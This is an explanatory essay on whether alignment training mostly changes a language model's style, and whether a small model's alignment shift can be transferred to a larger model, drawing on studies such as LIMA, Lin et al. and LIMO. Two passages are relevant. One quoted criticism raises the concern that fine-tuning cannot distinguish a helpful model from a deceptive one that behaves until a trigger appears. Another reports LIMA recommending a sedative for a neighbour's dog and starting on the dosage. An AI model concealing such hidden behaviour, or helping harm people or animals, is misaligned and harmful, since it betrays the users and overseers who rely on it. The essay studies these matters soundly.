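# Does superficial alignment justify transferring alignment from small to large language models?

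## What the hypothesis says and what transfer between model sizes means

Researchers at Meta and three universities proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill while it trains on a huge body of text, and the later training that turns it into a chat assistant mostly teaches it how to talk to users. If the later training changes so little, developers could perhaps do it once on a small, cheap model and transfer the change to a much larger one, an idea that also dates from 2023.

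### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero for a token the model treats as certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The difference between two log-probabilities gives the ratio of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.7 means that one is about twice the other.

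In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well across web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". One is Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with 405 billion parameters, and the other is Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built from it. Both had learned the fact and name George W. Bush, but the base model goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while the aligned model gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

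The two differ by alignment training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather example answers and train the base model further until it gives the tokens of those answers a high probability. The classic next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used both steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The fine-tuning used only about 13,000 prompts and the reward model about 33,000. Yet labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which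 is more than a hundred times larger.

The reinforcement step carries a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. KL divergence measures the distance: sample responses from the new model, and average how much higher their log-probability is under the new model than under the old one. It is zero when the two models are identical. Training then looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

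average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π_ref the starting model, and β a number that sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this problem. The best model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This equation can be solved for the reward, so anyone who has both models can compute the reward from them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

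### One definition, three readings

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) defines the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" when interacting with users. Pretraining text includes recipes, exam papers, forum arguments and news reports, and a base model may continue a prompt in the style of any of them. Under the hypothesis, alignment narrows this range to a subdistribution, the style of a helpful assistant.

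LIMA draws the corollary that if the hypothesis is correct and alignment is also largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Later discussion tends to leave out that condition. The paper tested the corollary with 1,000 examples.

The definition does not specify what counts as knowledge, a capability or a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute to this vagueness, which seems right because critics and defenders have often tested different claims. For instance, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into claims about knowledge, style and the number of examples. Its claim about knowledge leaves out the word "almost", so a single fact that a model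 learned after pretraining would refute this version but not the original.

Later work has conflated at least three readings of the hypothesis. On the style reading, alignment changes how a model talks and little else. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared aligned models with their base models token by token and concluded that alignment mainly teaches the language style of an AI assistant, while the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still summarises the whole hypothesis as a claim about output style rather than core capabilities.

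A model that keeps getting more answers right after it has the format right would count against the style reading. Raghavendra and colleagues report this for mathematics, where formatting improved within about 100 examples and reasoning kept improving with thousands more. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar split, in which minimal supervision teaches the form and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

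The elicitation reading, in which post-training brings out abilities the base model already has, allows for such gains. Lambert defends this view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, comparing post-training to Formula 1, where teams keep much the same chassis and engine all season and get faster by improving the aerodynamics. Lambert's team raised the average test score of one small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining alone. That gain is hardly superficial, and Lambert rejects the word. If a base model learns to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then scores higher on other hard tests, more than its tone has changed.

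An ability that the base model lacked in every form would be evidence against elicitation, as would the correct use of a fact from after its pretraining data ended. New facts are easy to test for, but new abilities are much harder because nobody can try every prompt on a base model. Interconnects concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. The elicitation reading is therefore consistent with most experiments partly because few experiments could disprove it.

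Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer the information reading, that alignment adds little information to what is already in the base model. They take the pretrained weights as given and ask for the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a chosen score on a task. The program may contain training examples, new parameters or a prompt, all measured in bits. The hypothesis then says that a short program is enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the pretrained model. A task of practical interest for which only long programs reach a high score would be a counterexample, and many such tasks would refute the hypothesis. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so experiments give only upper limits, and failing to find a short program does not prove that there is none. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also do not set a length below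 which adaptation counts as superficial, and say there is no principled way to choose one.

Evidence that alignment takes few bits of information is only weak evidence for the reading that it changes only style. For example, a one-line prompt that tells a model to answer every question falsely adds almost no information and relies on abilities the model already had, but it changes more than the style of the answers. Conversely, teaching a model to imitate a minor novelist exactly would change only its style, but might take a great deal of text.

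### Applying a small model's change to a large one

The alignment shift of a token or response is the log-probability that the aligned model gives it minus the log-probability given by the base model it was trained from. A positive shift means that alignment training made the text more likely. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the behavior delta.

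The shift for a whole response is also called the implicit reward. This name comes from applying the DPO result in reverse. However an aligned model was trained, its probabilities are the ones that would result from maximising a reward equal to the shift, with a KL penalty weighted at β = 1. The name can be slightly misleading, because even a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, has an implicit reward.

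Cross-scale transfer means applying a small model's alignment shift to a larger model, to approximate the result of aligning the larger model directly. The usual example uses Meta's Llama 2 family, which has a base model and a chat model at both 7 billion (7B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Suppose someone has both 7B models and the 70B base model, and wants a 70B chat model. At each step of generation, they add the 7B shift to the 70B base model's log-probabilities, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. They hope to combine the 7B chat model's habits with the 70B model's knowledge.

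Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 7B base model gives 50% to his year of birth, which doesn't answer the question, 25% to Paris, which is correct, and 25% to a wrong city. The 7B chat model has been trained to answer what the user asked, so it gives the year only 5%, but it lacks the fact and gives Paris 45% and the wrong city 50%. Alignment has divided the year's probability by ten and roughly doubled that of both cities. The 70B base model has the fact but still favors the year, with 60% on the year, 35% on Paris and 5% on the wrong city. Multiplying its figures by the small models' factors and rescaling gives Paris about 80%, although neither the 7B chat model nor the 70B base model ranks Paris first.

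*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han et al., 2024) also applies the shift while the large model generates text, without changing its weights. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He et al., 2024) instead uses the shift as a training signal for the larger model. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea outside language, transferring an implicit reward from a small to a large flow model, a type of generator used mostly for images.

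The most obvious reason to transfer alignment from a small model to a large one is the cost of training the large one. The reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, a mid-sized open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, according to Lambert. Another reason is limited access. Companies often keep their models' weights private, and Liu and colleagues point out that their method needs only the large model's predictions.

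Safety is another motive for transfer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that RLHF works well when human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, and that this will fail for models far more capable than people. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no evaluator could reliably judge. Their experiments train strong models on the labels of weak ones, which is a different method from copying a shift. But the same concern could be a reason to align a model small enough for people to check, then transfer the result to a larger one. People would be checking the small model only on tasks it can do, however. It cannot write the million lines either, so checking it alone would not test how the larger model behaves on such tasks.

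Most of this work uses "alignment" in a modest sense. Zhou and colleagues write about aligning a model to end tasks and user preferences. They collected answers in the style of a helpful assistant, and only 13 of their 1,000 training prompts had any toxic or malicious content. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to broader human values. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the behaviour to be transferred was writing summaries between 20 and 30 tokens long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call their models "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. A method that transfers politeness, instruction following and refusals between models would be useful, but this would not show that it can transfer good values.

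Even for politeness, evidence that alignment changes each model only a little does not show that it changes small and large models in the same way. That evidence comes from comparing a model with its own base, one size at a time, and two models can each alter one token in twenty but alter different tokens. Transfer seems plausible for a format, which does not seem to depend on model size, since "answer what the user asked, politely, and then stop" would be the same instruction for a 7B model and a 70B model. Transfer looks shakier on the elicitation reading, because a large model has abilities that the small one lacks and that the small model's training could not have brought out.

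## What training on a thousand examples shows

The best-known evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from the paper that named it. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, they trained a model called LIMA on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, then had people compare its answers with those of the leading chat assistants of April 2023.

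### Building and testing LIMA

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from public websites. Zhou and colleagues took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit community whose members write stories from a given premise. They selected for style as well as quality, keeping only top Stack Exchange answers with a strong score and removing any that were very short, were very long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. They wrote another 200 examples themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, editing some to match. As a result, the prompts varied widely but the responses were similar in style. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, whereas pretraining uses trillions.

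Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B using only supervised fine-tuning, without preference data or a reward model. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out forum text while its answers got better. Because this usual measure of progress was unhelpful, they chose the stopping point by hand, using 50 extra prompts.

The test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the paper's authors. The two groups had talked a good deal beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that this shows in the data. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with a rival model's and picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

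Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers. They rated half of them excellent, and only six (12%) failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the 50 prompts resembled something in the training data, so they graded more answers until they had 20 to prompts that did not. Of these 20, 45% were excellent and 20% failed, which is not much worse, though the sample is very small.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the instructions within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from nothing, so it probably learned to do this from pretraining text, and the dialogues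 made it use the ability.

LIMA did less well on safety. Thirteen of its training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It declined to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedative and began to explain the dosage.

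To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored higher after training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples than on 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. They attributed the difference to Stack Exchange's more varied prompts, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality and style filters lowered the score by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve it.

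In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues report that in preliminary tests they could tune the 7B model with 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. This hints that a small model is harder to align than a large one, although the footnote gives no scores and the smaller models were also trained with different settings. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* similarly conjectures that, for reasoning, larger base models may need even less fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can start to work. Its experiments used only one model, with 1 billion parameters, so they don't test this conjecture.

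### Ties, missing benchmarks and a confident tone

The forum post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* criticises the headline figures for counting ties as successes. It estimates how often raters would have favoured LIMA if ties had not been allowed, assuming that the strength of raters' preferences follows a bell curve, with ties in a band around zero.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | Estimated LIMA share without ties |
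|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The complaint is fair, because "equal or preferred in 43% of cases" sounds like near parity, although LIMA won only 18% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and lost 57%. But however the ties are counted, most of these comparisons are a poor test of the hypothesis, because GPT-4, Claude and Bard differ from LIMA in their pretraining as well as their alignment. A loss to GPT-4 could mean that 1,000 examples are too few, or that GPT-4 has the better base model.

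The exception is Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues trained from the same base model as LIMA, on 52,000 examples that other researchers had produced mostly by automatic means. LIMA won about twice as often as it lost to Alpaca, which is good evidence that a few carefully prepared examples can work better than many less carefully prepared ones. A comparison between LIMA and LLaMA 65B trained with full RLHF would have been even more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

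The post also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge or TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. In the comments, one reader calls the critique overstated, since benchmarks have faults and models may have seen the questions in training. Another points out that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training rarely improves. That is true, and the hypothesis predicts it, so testing LLaMA 65B before and after training on the 1,000 examples would have been an easy check.

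On safety, the post's author notes that Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the sensitive prompts themselves and tried them on no other model, so the 80% has no baseline. The author also argues, on theoretical grounds, that a small set of well-behaved answers fits a helpful character and a deceptive one who behaves until some trigger arrives equally well, so fine-tuning on the set cannot distinguish them. A commenter replies that, under the hypothesis, tuning need not eliminate bad responses, and the post's author concedes that "sufficiently" tuned might mean safe only 80% of the time. LIMA meets that standard, though it would be a low one for a product. Later researchers who gave Llama 2 models LIMA-style tuning found that harmful answers stayed common.

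The most serious objection was to one-off judgements by crowd workers, because style easily sways such judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores for coding and general knowledge did not improve either.

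Gudibande and colleagues attributed the high ratings to the model imitating ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After fine-tuning, it did so in 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without a background in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

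Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from exact-match scoring, which can mark down a chatty answer even when it contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Even so, human preference is weak evidence that a model knows more or can do more, and LIMA's main results are human preferences.

The same findings also support the hypothesis that LIMA was meant to test. More imitation data changed the models' style but not their knowledge, while a larger base model steadily raised scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to draw them out. Their models also became less toxic as they learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT does, which suggests that refusals, at least obvious ones, are easy to copy. However,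 whether a few thousand examples improve a skill seems to depend heavily on whether they exercise that skill. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on 6,000 short factual questions instead of general conversation, Natural Questions scores rose to 22 for the 7B model and 27 for the 13B model.

### Skills that grow with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples for one task at a time: school mathematics, coding, following instructions, or questions that take two steps to answer. Then they scored the models on standard tests of the same task. In each case accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

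P = a × D^(1/b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. With b well above 1, every further point of accuracy costs more examples than the last, but the curve never goes flat. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics b is about 7.3, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by about 1.4. The coefficients that Raghavendra and colleagues publish imply these scores on GSM8k, a set of school word problems:

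| Model | b | Score after 100 examples | Score after 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.3 | 20% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.9 | 44% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.3 | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.1 | 53% | 86% |

The same extra examples add 11 points to the smallest Llama 2 model and 38 to the largest. Most of this difference comes from the large model's higher starting point rather than from faster proportional improvement, since b shows no consistent trend with size across the tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues did fewer training runs at 70B because of the cost, so the curves for the largest models are based on less data.

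They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8k test and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version 84% of the time and the mathematics version less than 1% of the time. Preference ratings were therefore nearly useless for measuring accuracy in mathematics, although the judge did favour the more accurate model on two-step questions.

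Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error, and found that the models learned formatting quickly but improved at reasoning slowly. This is strong evidence against the style reading, but weaker evidence that the training taught the models anything new. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so the base models scored low partly because the prompt didn't make the task clear. A base model with a good prompt might have solved many of the same problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed their information reading partly in response to results like these.

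To test for new knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. The first asks for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The second requires a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on two-step questions about older facts.

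| Percentage correct | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Fine-tuned: direct | Fine-tuned: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge. The direct scores after training partly reflect memorisation, because the models had trained on those questions, but the two-step questions were new to them. This refutes the strict version of the hypothesis, which omits "almost", but deliberately teaching models a hundred facts does not show that ordinary alignment training teaches many. Both models also kept inventing details about the events, and the base model did so more often.

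In the first row of the table, the fine-tuned model scored 32% on direct questions and the base model scored 8%, although neither was supposed to have been trained on the events. The fine-tuned model may have guessed better, or some of the facts may have been in the pretraining data after all. Either way, fine-tuning quadrupled the score without supplying any news, much as one would expect on the elicitation reading.

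Lambert uses that reading to explain why both sides have good evidence. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that the LIMA paper reached some important intuitions for the wrong reasons. Training on a few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. In Lambert's view, this is why Meta would not train its own chat models on the LIMA data alone. Supporters of the main rival view, that alignment training teaches specific skills, can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which scores kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert answers that the great majority of that improvement came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since reached much higher scores. If so few problems can raise scores that much, the model probably had the ability before this training.

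The argument is plausible, but it relies on inferring that the model already has the skill because the method needs few problems. A method can also need few problems because it lets the model try many solutions to each one, which extracts more from each problem. Lambert also remarks that bigger base models can absorb far more diverse changes than smaller ones. If so, how much alignment training can bring out depends on the model's size.

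### Competition mathematics from 800 examples

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case for few-example training in reasoning. They proposed that a small number of well-chosen worked solutions can bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has already covered the field thoroughly. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems, removed those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They ranked the solutions by quality and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 of the best.

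On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, the model's score rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Training on half as many examples gave 57.5%, and training on 2,000 gave 69.6%. Across ten benchmarks, some very different from the training problems, the LIMO model averaged 78.1%, against 58.3% for the same starting model trained on a general set of 114,000 reasoning examples. Training on a different set of 100,000 left the model worse than before. As in LIMA, the quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity, but here the model gave more correct answers, which a more confident tone alone could not achieve.

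"Few examples" slightly understates what LIMO needed, though. The starting model had already gone through alignment training, so the result does not show what pretraining alone provides. Much of the work also went into choosing the 800 examples, with help from other reasoning models. Lambert's reservation about both LIMO and LIMA is that they encourage people to think a small dataset is enough by itself. He is less critical of s1, a similar project from the same period, because it focused on a way to get more out of longer reasoning.

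The results depended heavily on the starting model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 800 examples, and it reached 9.2% on AIME. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. When they trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes in the same way, the 72B model scored 68.3% and the 3B model 2.5%. The examples therefore added at most 2.5 points to the 3B model, compared with almost 47 for Qwen2.5-32B. The gap between sizes was much smaller on easier problems.

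This fits well with the elicitation reading and the resulting doubt about transferring a small model's change to a larger model. After training on the LIMO examples, the 3B model still failed nearly every AIME problem. Its alignment shift might contain some useful habits, such as writing out longer solutions, but the model had hardly ever used them successfully on problems this hard.

None of these experiments tried transferring alignment from a small model to a large one. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA at both 7B and 65B, but they trained each model directly, as Raghavendra and colleagues and Ye and colleagues did with every model they tested. Their results show that a strong base model needs little data to become a passable assistant, and sometimes to become much better at mathematics, but not that small and large models change in the same way. The results also remove part of the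 reason for transfer, because if 1,000 examples and a short training run are enough for a 65B model, a developer who has its weights can align it directly.

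## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Training on few examples gives only indirect evidence about how much alignment changes a model, because a small dataset could still cause a large change. Lin and colleagues measured the change directly by comparing base and aligned models token by token. Their results are the main support for the style reading and also encouraged attempts at transfer. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) ask whether anyone needs to train large aligned models if they differ from their base models at only a few tokens.

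### Counting shifted positions

The aligned model first answers a user's question by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. At each position in the answer, Lin and colleagues then give the base model the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. They record the base rank, which is where the aligned model's token falls when the base model's possible next tokens are ordered from most to least likely. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, meaning both models have the same top token. It is marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

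They used 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 tested whether the model would respond safely. Lin and colleagues report these results for three pairs of 7B models:

| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B (SFT) | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct (SFT) | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

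For Llama 2 7B Chat, 92.2% of tokens were therefore among the base model's top three. The paper's main text gives the range of shifted tokens as 5% to 7%, which doesn't fit the 7.8% for this pair. Its conclusion gives 5% to 8%, which fits all three pairs after rounding, so the narrower range looks like a mistake.

In a 250-token answer from Llama 2 7B Chat, about 194 positions would be unshifted, 36 marginal and 20 shifted. Producing that answer from the base model would require replacing its top choice at the 56 marginal and shifted positions, or more than one token in five. The usual summary, that alignment changes 5% to 8% of tokens, counts only the shifted positions.

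The tokens that shifted most often included "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "However", "sorry", "cannot" and the beginning of "Remember", which usually introduces a final reminder to the user. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. When a user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length were unshifted. Lin and colleagues based their conclusions about style and knowledge on this pattern.

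Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities also fell as the response went on. The average base rank was below 5 soon after the fifth token, and the base model's probability for the chosen token came close to 1 near the end.

### The shared prefix

In this test, the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's answer up to that point, even where it would have chosen a different token earlier. If 77.7% of positions match and the matches are independent, the chance of ten matches in a row is only about 8%. Writing on its own, the base model would probably diverge from the aligned model's answer within the first few tokens, and even sooner than this estimate implies, because the disagreements cluster at the start.

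In one of Lin and colleagues' case studies, Mistral 7B Instruct was asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name and answered that it had not. Its base model, prompted with a few example answers, correctly named Meta. Once the answer begins "No, Facebook corporation did", the base model would probably also continue with "not change its name". The count might then show one shifted token followed by unshifted ones, even though the answer had changed from right to wrong.

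The KL divergence may also fall because both models become nearly certain of the next word as the text grows, which leaves them little room to disagree, whatever alignment training did to them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that base and aligned models usually become more predictable as they write. By substituting different prefixes, they traced most of this change to a general tendency of language models that condition on their own text, separate from alignment. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise attributes the shrinking gap between base and instruction-tuned models to the longer context.

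The objection is weaker against the claim about knowledge. Lin and colleagues note that the base model can answer the dog question fluently from the prefix "Thank you for asking! The", which contains no information about dogs. If the model then produces "Chihuahua", it must have learned the fact in pretraining. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the facts come from pretraining than that alignment changes little else.

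The two models also received different prompts. Lin and colleagues gave the aligned models their official chat templates and recommended system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question), but gave the base models a plain question-and-answer template. The system prompt for Llama 2 Chat contains the words "assistant" and "socially unbiased", and both "assistant" and the fragment "soci" are on that model's list of frequently shifted tokens. Some of the 7.8% may come from instructions that only the aligned model received.

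The end-of-text marker comes first on all three lists of shifted tokens. This suggests that alignment teaches a model when to stop, though the prompts may also contribute, since the base model's template opens the answer with a code mark and the model would naturally finish with a closing one. Both differences in the prompts probably exaggerate the effect of training, so with matched prompts the count might have supported the hypothesis even more.

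### Equal ranks and unequal probabilities

A rank is a crude summary of a probability. In an answer about who created Superman, Llama 2 7B Chat names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and calls them "two American comic book artists and writers". Lin and colleagues show both models' probabilities for the token after "comic book":

| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
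| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The chat model's token, "artists", is third on the base model's list, so the position is marginal. The probability of "artists" rose by a factor of 3.7, an alignment shift of about 1.3. If the chat model had given "writers" 49% and "artists" 45%, the position would have counted as unshifted, although the probabilities would have changed almost as much. The choice between the two words also matters little to a reader who wants to know who created Superman.

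Yang and colleagues measured how much such probabilities change in general. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor expresses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as a number of equally likely tokens. A model that gives four tokens equal probability at every step has a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The tested models ranged from 8B to 70B, so this reduction is not confined to small models.

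Sharpening can change what users see even when every top token stays the same, if the program samples from the probabilities, as most chat products do. Suppose a base model gives its top token 60% at each of ten positions, and the aligned model gives the same tokens 95%. By the standard count, all ten positions are unshifted. But the base model would write that exact sequence about 0.6% of the time and the aligned model about 60% of the time, so the alignment shift of the sequence is about 4.6.

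Cross-scale transfer applies the alignment shift at every position, including those classed as unshifted. So two aligned models could shift the same few tokens and still differ a good deal in what they would transfer to a larger model.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless favor a superficial explanation of the sharpening. When they began a base model's answer with a short opening in the style of an aligned model, its branching factor also dropped quickly. They hypothesize that alignment steers the model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable paths that the base model already had. This hypothesis would fit the elicitation reading well.

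### How much a single token matters

The frequently shifted tokens include "cannot", "never" and "always", which affect more than style. Changing "can" to "cannot" reverses a pharmacist's advice about taking two medicines together, and changing one digit of a dose could be just as serious. Twenty shifted tokens in a 250-token answer might all be pleasantries, or they might include a "not" that reverses the advice.

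A low percentage of shifted tokens also cannot show by itself whether training changed a model's style or added knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same three categories to models given further pretraining on a specialised field, which is meant to add knowledge. Ordinary further pretraining shifted 5.6% of positions in one comparison and 4.4% in another, for mathematics. These figures are close to those for the aligned models Mistral Instruct (5.2%) and Vicuna (4.8%).

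The case for the style reading therefore depends on which tokens shifted, but the lists may be misleading because they rank tokens by how often they shifted across many answers. This favors words like "However", which can appear in an answer on any subject, over words like "Chihuahua", which rarely appears outside answers about dogs. Even if alignment changed one important content word in every answer, those words would mostly differ from answer to answer, and few would make the lists. A better test would sort all the shifted tokens, including the rare ones, by their role in the answer.

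*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences between two models by finding the positions where the KL divergence was highest. This method mostly found formatting habits, such as whether a model marks a heading with hash signs or bold type, and missed the more interesting differences in behaviour. Token-level comparisons may find mostly style partly because style differences are the easiest for them to detect.

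Some changes only appear in whole answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment suppresses irrelevant content and moves models towards longer responses that each cover information the base model would have spread over several. In Lin and colleagues' tests, answers from Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 247 words, compared with 162 for the base model with a plain template. Covering five points instead of two might take only a few shifted tokens, such as the numbers that begin each item in a list, but a user would notice the difference.

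*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a more principled way to weigh tokens. Let S be the probability that a model's answer counts as aligned, according to some judge. For small changes in the model's probabilities, the change in S is approximately

ΔS ≈ Σ P(prefix) × Σ q(token) × Δp(token)

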